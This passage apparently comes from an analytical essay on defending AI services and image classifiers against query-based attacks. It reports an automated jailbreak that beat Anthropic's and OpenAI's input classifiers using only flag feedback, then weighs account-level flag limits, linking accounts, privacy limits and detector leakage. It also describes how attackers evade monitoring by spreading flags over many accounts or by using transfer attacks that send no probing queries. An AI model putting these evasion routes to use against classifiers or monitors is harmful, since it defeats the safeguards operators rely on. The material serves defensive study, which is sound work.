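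*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, reports that an automated attack defeated Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers with about 660,000 queries and the input classifier of OpenAI's GPT-5 with about 800,000. The attack's only feedback was whether each query was flagged. The researchers used accounts that were exempt from bans, and they expect that repeated flags would probably have gotten ordinary accounts banned. The UK AI Security Institute says the attack is difficult to stop in individual interactions and recommends monitoring batches of queries as well.

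The queries cost only $330 and $210, which would deter almost no one. The flags could be a much greater obstacle. Suppose that a classifier flags 0.1% of an honest user's queries and half of an attacker's, and that the service suspends an account at its fifth flag. Within 100 queries, an honest user has about a 1 in 14 million chance of suspension, while the attacker is almost certain to be suspended. The service can therefore identify the attacker from the sequence of queries even though its classifier misses half of them.

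This calculation assumes that false alarms are independent and equally rare for everyone. Some honest users, such as toxicologists or crime novelists, may set off the classifier repeatedly because of their work. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, such a user has a 56% chance of reaching five flags within 100 queries. The service could review such accounts before suspending them, or use a different limit for customers whose work it has verified.

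An attacker can also spread the flags over many accounts. Under the same assumptions, an attack of 660,000 queries would produce 330,000 flags and use up 66,000 accounts at five flags each, nearly three times the 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic alleged. To count flags across accounts, a service has to link them, for example by a shared payment method. Honest people may share one too, as employees of the same company often do, so a link is a better reason for closer examination than for an automatic ban.

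Monitoring across queries also requires storing information about what people ask. Chen and colleagues warn that keeping queries longer than necessary creates privacy risks. Their detector can store the encoder's 256 numbers instead of the picture, and Blacklight can store its hashes, which don't allow anyone to reconstruct the picture directly.

Privacy rules can also make it harder to know how often a safety classifier is wrong. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner and Akpinar, 2026) considers services where no person may read users' inputs, and stricter ones where no other model may inspect them either. The authors tried to predict a classifier's mistakes under both rules, using fingerprints of the inputs under the stricter one. Their best method improved accuracy, averaged over classes, by up to 25 percentage points, but results varied sharply across classifiers and data sets. An operator who can't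 inspect inputs may therefore have only a rough estimate of how many honest users a flag limit would suspend.

### Monitoring and the five tests

Stateful defences meet the requirement to specify an attacker and a limited resource. That resource is accounts in Chen and colleagues' defence and time in Blacklight, where the attacker has to wait for the next deletion of records.

A principled defence must also work when the attacker knows how it works. It may keep a key secret, such as Blacklight's secret number or the weights of the similarity encoder, but the detector's reactions give the attacker information about that key. Chen and colleagues calculate that an attacker who watches when the service cancels an account can learn about 5.6 bits about the encoder from each account, and they expect that using this would take thousands of accounts. The operator can reduce the leak to at most 4.4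 bits per account by delaying each ban until the account's query count reaches the next power of two, but this may let an attack finish with half as many accounts. The secrets have not been the main weakness, since adaptive attacks have defeated several of these defences anyway.

The operator also can't calculate a minimum number of accounts or days that any attack would need. The 97 accounts and the 1,092 days are measurements of the best attacks that the designers tried, and a better attack could need far fewer. The theorems of Hooda and colleagues don't provide this minimum, because they give an upper bound on the detection rate and the operator needs a lower bound.

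Monitoring requires that the attacker have no other source of information, and this is the hardest requirement to meet. Chen and colleagues say their method can't detect an attack that sends no queries before the final one, such as a transfer attack. They therefore combined it with a form of adversarial training that uses examples prepared on several other networks. The error rate under their strongest transfer attack fell from 73.8% to 14.4%, but the error rate on ordinary pictures rose from 7.8% to 14.6%. Even the combination doesn't stop an attacker who will accept any misclassified picture. If the classifier is right 92% of the time, that attacker needs to submit about 13 unrelated photographs on average to get an error, and these form no pattern that a detector could find.

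Whether honest users can tolerate monitoring depends mainly on how the service responds to an alarm. A rejected query is a minor inconvenience, since they can try again with another picture. They may lose their work if the service cancels their account, but a service that only rejects queries lets an attacker keep trying without penalty until the detector misses something.
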